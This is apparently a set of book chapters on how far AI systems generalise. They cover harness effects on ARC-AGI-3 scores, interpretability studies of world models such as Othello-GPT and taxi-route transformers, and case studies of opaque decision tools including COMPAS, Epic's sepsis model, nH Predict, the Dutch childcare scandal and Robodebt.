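Astra's two scores come from the same model on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's choices back to the game. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". If it works out on turn 12 that a door opens only while a light is red but doesn't write that down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses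 long histories instead of cutting them off.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. The two headline figures come from different levels, but comparing scores at the same level gives much the same result. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. So Astra's lower scores with the Standard harness came mostly from losing memory within a game.

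In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82 once it could keep its reasoning. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose to 38.3%, nearly five times the official 7.8%. OpenAI described the increase as a tripling, so it was probably comparing scores on a different set of games.

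The Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies because every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter is probably a better guide to what Astra can do, because it lets Astra remember its earlier thinking, as people do when they play the games.

### Skill, practice or software

A high score can reflect general skill, training aimed at the test, or help from the surrounding software, called the harness. Researchers can measure the harness's contribution by changing it while keeping the model fixed, and then by trying it on an unfamiliar game. In one experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the harness evidently contained much of the solution. Chollet rules out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according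 to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning without supplying solutions, and Astra's 99.9% came from games outside the public set.

Keeping the test games hidden stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but not from giving it thousands of similar games to practise on. To detect such practice, researchers need a different test of the same ability, preferably one the developer has never seen. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 scored about twenty times as much as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it improved far less and roughly tied with two other models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also reports that Opus 5 could state the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse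 than Opus 4.8 on a game with a more unusual mix of rules.

Ning thinks this pattern fits a model trained on data from the genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. The pattern is also close to what the sceptics predicted, but one private test by one person is weak evidence. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to better reasoning. Both explanations could be right, because a model that practises on many games may learn to explore and plan in ways that help on similar games but only a little on others. The same doubt applies to Astra, which OpenAI also released after the format became public.

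Astra's efficiency is the best evidence for general skill. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win the games. The baseline was the median among members of the public who finished the level. The Decoder's account of the launch describes a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten players. A network that could only repeat stored patterns would have needed many more attempts than people to learn the games' unstated rules. ARC Prize says the result does not make Astra an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

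### Longer and less defined work

FrontierMath Tier 4 tests models on very different content: research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the research group Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between and reduced it to 43 problems, but errors in the problems can't account for a rise that large. The problems require long chains of steps that probably appear nowhere in the training data, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks only fill gaps between examples. It is weaker evidence about how models do on problems without a definite answer.

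METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, many of them in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model can handle unfamiliar problems, because a task that takes a person two days may consist entirely of familiar steps.

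Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work that is both long and poorly defined. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The original researchers graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result.

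Two papers are a small sample, and graders may prefer answers that resemble their own. The models are also old for this field. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so its failure at research is weak evidence about models that score 70% or 80%. It is unclear whether the newer models would succeed, because a researcher often has to decide which goal is worth pursuing, while ARC-AGI-3 has a set goal that the model must discover.

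Several of the sceptics' older examples no longer apply to the best systems. A network has learned to combine new words, and models that keep their reasoning can solve the game that Opus 4.7 failed to solve. The remaining weaknesses are harder to describe. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in late 2026, calls it "almost" AGI for work at a computer. He found that it still did much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts. This is one user's impression, not a controlled test. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than new uses of known ones.

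## Whether trained networks contain models of the world

Two networks can earn the same score in very different ways. Darwiche compares a map with a list of turns. Travellers using either will arrive on time until a road is closed, and then only the map helps them find another route. Researchers have looked at how networks reach their answers to find out whether training ever produces something like the map.

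*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term "world model" is still loosely defined, covering systems from learned simulators to those that generate future observations and actions together. Companies also use the term for video generators. *Transformer* quotes the startup World Labs as conceding that such systems, including its own, show only "what a viewer would see, not what is".

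The experiments in this chapter mostly use a narrower definition, in which a network has a world model if its internal activity represents the present state of something, such as a game board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) adds that this representation should ideally be a homomorphism, meaning that changes in it mirror changes in the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a world model must predict which state will follow each possible action. A photograph of a chessboard, for example, represents the position but doesn't show how moving a bishop would change it.

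### Tags and hospital markings

Inspection has often found a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not outside it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. They used a feature-scoring method, which marks the pixels that contributed most to an answer. In some pictures the marked pixels were on a source tag, a line of text in the corner that appeared in about a fifth of the horse images. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it answered "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. The test images came from the same collection and carried the same tags, so the classifier's accuracy on them did not reveal the shortcut.

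Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found a more dangerous case in networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, described in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The positive and negative images came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. The networks relied partly on lettering at the edges of the images and on the position of the patients' shoulders. Random scores would rank an infected patient above an uninfected one half the time. The networks did so more than 99% of the time on new images from the same sources, but less than 80% of the time on images from other hospitals.

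### Reading and editing a game board

Removing a tag changes a network's input. Researchers can also change the activity inside a network, and the best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from transcripts such as "F5, D6, C3". Its input didn't include the board or the rules, or show that F5 is next to F6.

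After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization could not explain this. There are four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that started with a particular one of them. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers used probes to look for the board. A probe is a small second model that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. Here, the probes used a list of 512 numbers to predict whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares. Similar probes of an untrained network were wrong for about 26%, so training had made the board much easier to read from the activity.

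A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand does not use her age for anything. A powerful probe may also work out much of the board position itself, since the moves are enough to reconstruct it.

Intervention gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe decoded a slightly different board, such as one with a white disc turned black, and then let the network finish its calculation. If Othello-GPT used this representation, it should have predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even though the transcript still described the original one. It nearly always did, averaging 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, its predictions would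 have averaged 2.68 errors on the same boards. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 boards that cannot arise in legal play, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The training games could not have included those boards, so a list of familiar positions and replies could not have produced this result.

Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular, because assuming that a system will respond sensibly to every edit means already assuming that it has a causal model. Li and colleagues, however, measured the response instead of assuming it, and the result could have been different.

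Their one mistake was to conclude that the network represented the board in a complicated way. They based this on linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity and which failed on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that linear probes work well if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The first probes had failed because the colour that counts as "mine" changes every turn. Researchers could then edit the network's representation of the board simply by adding a list of numbers to the activity.

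Othello is an unusually easy world to learn, because the moves determine the whole board. Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that a representation learned from observation need not support predictions about interventions, because of ambiguities like the one in the example of the two boxes of lamps. Othello-GPT does not rebut his argument, because its transcripts contained no such ambiguity, but it does refute the broader claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which symbols tend to follow which.

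Ordinary language models show similar signs. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2, Meta's language model. But this does not establish that the model uses those coordinates when, for example, someone asks it for directions.

### Two ways to add

For some very small networks, researchers have worked out most of the procedure the network uses. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, which is addition on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Their clock had 113 hours, and they gave the network the answers for 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those answers and failed on the other pairs. Much later in training,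 it began to get the others right too.

The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes A = 270° and 5 becomes B = 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for A, and −0.87 and 0.5 for B. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0 − (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5

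sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = (−1 × −0.87) + 0 = 0.87

These values belong to an angle of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network in effect gives each hour, at angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score more than 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore repeats the calculation with several multiples of the angles and adds up the scores, which gives the right answer a clearly higher total than the others. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the activity that carried these angles, the network failed, but deleting the rest did not make it less accurate.

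Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic less elegantly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several models answered short arithmetic problems and found that they combined many simple rules rather than using a general procedure or a memorised table. Individual neurons responded to patterns in the problem, such as an answer within a certain range, and each made the answers that fit its pattern more likely. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour answers between 150 and 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those below 165, and only 158 satisfies all three. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a pattern, the models got worse at problems with that pattern.

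A collection of partial rules can solve sums that were not in the model's training data, so it is more than a lookup table. But it may fail on longer numbers if the rules no longer overlap in the right places. The method of angles, by contrast, works for every pair of numbers on its clock.

### Good routes from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers could learn a street map of Manhattan from taxi rides. They turned the pickup and drop-off points of the rides into lists of turns, and trained the transformers to predict the next turn. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. By the usual tests, the transformers had learned it. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were valid, they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their internal activity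 appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

Producing valid next steps is weak evidence that a network contains a model of the world, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet it makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

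The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same onward routes, while two that end at different corners should differ in at least one. The transformers did badly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predicted routes implied, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The transformers' route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours, as Darwiche would have expected of a traveller with only a list of turns.

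Othello-GPT did well on the same tests when trained on random games but badly when trained on championship games. Random play reaches strange positions that experts avoid, and that variety may force a network to learn the board. But the random collection was also more than a hundred times larger, so we can't tell from this comparison whether variety or quantity made the difference.

### Orbits without gravity

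Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with laws that also covered problems Kepler never considered. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would make the same advance in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained one on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted the paths of planets in unfamiliar solar systems. They then gave it a small set of examples of a new task, which was to state the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path.

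A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned this quickly. But the network predicted forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the sample of data. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit, so the network may have had little need to represent mass. That might explain a wrong formula, but not why the formula differed between samples.

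The researchers call their method an inductive bias probe, because it examines how a network fills in missing information after a few examples of a new task. For Othello, they gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on some labelled transcripts. Two transcripts that lead to the same board should then get the same label. The networks did this only weakly, and tended instead to group boards with the same legal next moves, even when the discs were in different places.

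This result and the experiments with edited boards can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A network may use a representation of the board to predict legal moves and still not use it when learning something new. On this evidence, some networks have representations that work for the task they trained on but help little with a new one. Newton's laws, by contrast, were valuable because people could apply them to tides and cannonballs as well as planets.

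### Does general ability require a model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because an agent can look at the world directly. If he was right, the search for models inside networks would have little bearing on general intelligence. Two theorems support the opposite view, that intelligent behaviour does need internal representations.

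Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that must cope with changed conditions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She knows about the treatment but must sort the patients by risk without first experimenting on them. An agent's regret is how much worse its decisions do, on average, than the best possible ones. Richens and Everitt proved that if regret stays low under every local change to the environment, and under every random mixture of such changes, then the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The model is more accurate when regret is lower, and exact when regret is zero.

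The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not change the environment. This holds for a doctor who assesses risk but not for one who gives treatment. The theorem also excludes a measure-zero set of finely tuned environments.

Richens and colleagues removed the changing conditions and considered agents that plan. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. Someone asks an agent to choose between two goals for ten pushes, signalling its choice with its first action. It can aim for at most k openings or for more than k. With k = 6, the first goal has a 35% chance and the second 65%, so a good agent picks the second. With k = 7, the first has a 62% chance, so it switches. Anyone who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, without ever touching the door. The general bound is:

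|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P̂ is the estimate of P inferred from the agent's choices. If P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, P̂ must be within 0.22 of P for n = 11 and within 0.07 for n = 101. Longer plans therefore require a more accurate model. An agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal without a model.

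The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The world's rules never change, the agent sees everything, and it always makes the same choice in the same situation. The agent "contains" a model only in the sense that its choices carry enough information to reconstruct one. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with the model. An agent could store its reply to each question about the door in a table, and the 70% could still be recovered from its replies. A table covering all possible goals would be impossibly large, so a real agent would presumably need something more compact, but the theorem does not prove this.

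Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the world. The theorem implies that a good enough agent has a model of all the states, even if they all look identical to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need such a model.

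The least realistic requirement is competence at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved for a simple class of agents that any imperfect agent will fall below any fixed standard on some goal if goals can be long enough. They therefore certify a model one transition at a time, using tasks that depend only on that transition. Outside the certified parts, a model reconstructed from behaviour will not match the real world. The taxi transformers are an example, since they were reliable on ordinary routes but not on detours. However, failure at some goals need not make the whole model inaccurate. In a simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals.

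Planning also requires less causal knowledge than adapting. If an agent's own actions did not include switching the two lamps, it could plan perfectly without learning which lamp controlled the other, but it would need to know as soon as somebody started holding one on. Pearl was therefore right that a sufficiently adaptable system needs a causal model. But as Richens and Everitt acknowledge, this does not show that current training supplies enough information to learn one.

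### Functions that are also models

Othello-GPT and the clock network are both fitted functions, and both contain working models of their small worlds, so Darwiche's distinction between functions and models can't be strict. The distinction is still a useful warning, because the taxi transformers were also fitted functions and predicted almost as well without a coherent map. Researchers have to examine a particular network to find out whether it contains a model, and of what.

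Inspection can also reveal differences in how broadly classifiers will work that their scores don't show. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the horse classifier with a deep neural network that recognised horses about equally well. The marked pixels for the neural network were mostly on the horse and rider, so it was much more likely to work on photographs from a new source. Once the researchers knew about the tag, they could predict which pictures would fool the other classifier.

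Most of these methods require someone who already knows the right model. Li and colleagues could check against the actual board, and Vafa and colleagues could check against a street map and Newton's laws. Nobody has a correct model of everything that a large language model has read about, so researchers can check only parts of it, such as the locations of cities. The networks with clear results were also tiny compared with the leading systems of 2026, so the clock and taxi studies are weak evidence about those systems.

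Failed searches for a representation are especially hard to interpret. A probe may find nothing because researchers are looking for the wrong features, such as black and white discs in an Othello network that represents them as "mine" and "yours". By contrast, if editing a representation changes a network's behaviour in the predicted way, the network must be using it.

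## What happened when opaque systems made high-stakes decisions

The networks in the previous chapter played Othello, added numbers and recognised horses, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Courts, hospitals, insurers and welfare offices have relied on scores that the people affected could not examine, sometimes with serious results. Opacity did not necessarily cause the harm. Some models are too complex for anyone to follow, and a readable model would remedy that. It would not stop a company from keeping a simple model secret or training it to predict the wrong thing, or stop the institution that uses it from ignoring complaints.

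### A secret risk score

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, told journalists the formula included factors such as education and employment but refused to share the calculations.

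ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, found that predictions of reoffending were right 61% of the time, and predictions of violent reoffending only 20%. The mistakes differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

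Northpointe replied that a score meant the same thing for both races. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were roughly right, and a small example shows how that is possible. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 people in another. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

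| | Group with 50 reoffenders | Group with 20 reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged people who do not | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with more reoffenders. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can have both equally reliable flags and equal error rates across the groups. Publishing the formula would not have resolved this conflict. The records also show arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing.

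Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some reoffenders in its data whom the two-year window should have excluded, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changes the racial gap in wrong scores. It undermines Northpointe's figures more, because the share of high-scoring people who reoffend depends on the overall rate.

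A Wisconsin court case raised the separate problem of secrecy. In 2013 police arrested Eric Loomis in a car that someone had used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him a high risk on all three scales, and the judge cited it when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company would not disclose how it had calculated them.

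Wisconsin's supreme court unanimously ruled against Loomis in 2016. It found no violation of his rights because the judge had other, independent reasons for the sentence, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. It also required that the scores come with warnings about the tool's limitations, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports. The justices themselves learned little about the tool, and one objected in a concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

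The ruling's warning that a score may be wrong doesn't help a defendant show that a particular score is wrong. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record, who noticed that an official had answered one of his COMPAS questions incorrectly. The parole board had refused to release him, and he could not show how much the mistake mattered because the weight of each answer was secret. Researchers who later tried to reconstruct parts of the formula found people whose scores looked too low for their criminal histories, but could not tell whether these were errors.

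Little of this was due to complexity. Northpointe's guide for practitioners described the score for violent crime as a weighted sum of five inputs, such as age and history of violence, and withheld only the weights. ProPublica did not measure how many extra months anyone spent in prison because of a score. The courts are partly to blame, since the program's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

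### Two hospital predictions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment greatly improves a patient's chances. Epic supplies medical-records software to hundreds of American hospitals. The software included a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis. The company's own figures suggested that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time.

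Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. When a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk score only 63% of the time. At the threshold they studied, it raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis or later developed it, so staff would have had many false alarms to check and good reason to start ignoring the alerts.

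The study didn't measure whether the model caused deaths or delays. Doctors noticed many of the cases the model missed, and it flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom they had not treated promptly. Epic replied that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their hospital, as it advised customers to do. In 2022 Epic released a new version and recommended that hospitals train it on their patients' records.

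Journalists at the health news site STAT reported that the original model's inputs included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Such an order is a good sign of sepsis, but a warning that depends on it comes after the doctor already suspects sepsis. A later Michigan study found that the model did about as well as a coin toss on predictions made before staff had shown any suspicion. The antibiotic order was a shortcut, like the tag on the horse photographs. The model was a form of logistic regression, like the bank's loan model in the first chapter, so an expert with the formula could have seen which inputs it used. Epic's secrecy made that harder, and hospitals adopted the model before anyone had published a large independent test.

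The second hospital prediction had a different fault. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and they use software to choose the patients. One widely used product, from UnitedHealth's Optum division, predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and used the prediction as a measure of need.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the software's scores with medical records at a large academic hospital and published the results in *Science* in 2019. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted costs, and American hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly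 because black patients had worse access to care. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how ill black patients were. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to qualify, the proportion of black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers did not need to understand the formula to find the problem, because they could compare patients' scores with their costs and health records. They then worked with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the black patients in that group had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than the white patients. Training the model to predict a mixture of illness and cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. Nearly all the harm came from using cost as the target, and a perfectly readable model that predicted cost would have produced the same gap.

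### A forecast of recovery time

UnitedHealth is also defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool owned by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

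The company says that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson described it as a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need. The plaintiffs say that it replaced doctors' judgement. According to a STAT investigation cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, internal documents set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. If that goal applied to each patient, a projection of 20 days would leave less than five hours' leeway. If it applied to the average over many patients, staff would have more discretion but still a strong reason to follow the forecast.

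Headlines often give the tool a "90% error rate", a figure that comes from the plaintiffs' claim that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that those who did won about 90% of the time. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90% and still be unacceptable.

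HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found a similar pattern in requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. These reversals are good evidence of bad initial decisions. However, the reversal rate for the whole review was 95%, and the report does not mention nH Predict, so it is weak evidence that this tool caused them.

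A judge has allowed the plaintiffs to argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers intended, and whether they designed it to replace physicians (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company may withhold the data, rules and source code because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to a breach-of-contract claim. The plaintiffs could therefore win by proving who made the decisions, without learning why the tool projected 19 days rather than 40.

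No court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. The company denied liability again in its September *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The court had not yet certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may move, since the court extended one deadline in a later *Scheduling Order* (2026) and asked the parties to propose changes to others. If the allegations are true, the main fault lies with managers who turned a forecast into a limit. Secrecy has made the allegations hard to check, and outsiders cannot yet say whether the model's complexity matters at all.

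### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents who work can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to decide which applications its officials should check. It had trained the model on past applications labelled correct or incorrect, and the model gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no information about what had raised the score. They therefore couldn't tell parents why they were under investigation.

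Most of the harm came from what the authority did after the check. If officials found that a signature was missing or that the family had not paid a small parental contribution, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them a payment plan. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government later recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

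Parents had complained for years. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority and an internal legal adviser recommended compensation, but the authority did not act on her advice. Until 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming the full amount. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament kept investigating, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The cabinet resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality.

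The model's share of the harm is uncertain. Many victims came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their entire childcare agency, not because of a risk score. Opacity made the process worse because officials could not question a score that came without reasons. But even with a fully readable model, the authority would still have demanded the whole benefit back over a missing signature, and courts and managers would have allowed it.

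### A simple rule and a readable model

Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable harm without a learned model. From 2015, the government looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the fortnightly income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. It divided each annual figure by 26 and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, so the rule assigns her 1,000 dollars for every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100 dollars, then by this rule she was overpaid by 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights. The government bills her for 5,850 dollars, although she owes nothing.

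Anyone can check this arithmetic, although the early letters did not explain it clearly. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against such debts, but the government neither challenged their rulings nor stopped the scheme. In November 2019, it finally conceded a test case. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that. In 2023, a royal commission that had heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides called it "neither fair nor legal".

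Amsterdam, by contrast, tried to avoid the mistakes of the childcare scandal with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate more closely. The city chose a readable type of model that adds up separate contributions from 15 characteristics. It also left out nationality and gender, consulted experts and tested for bias. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* published an account of the project in 2025.

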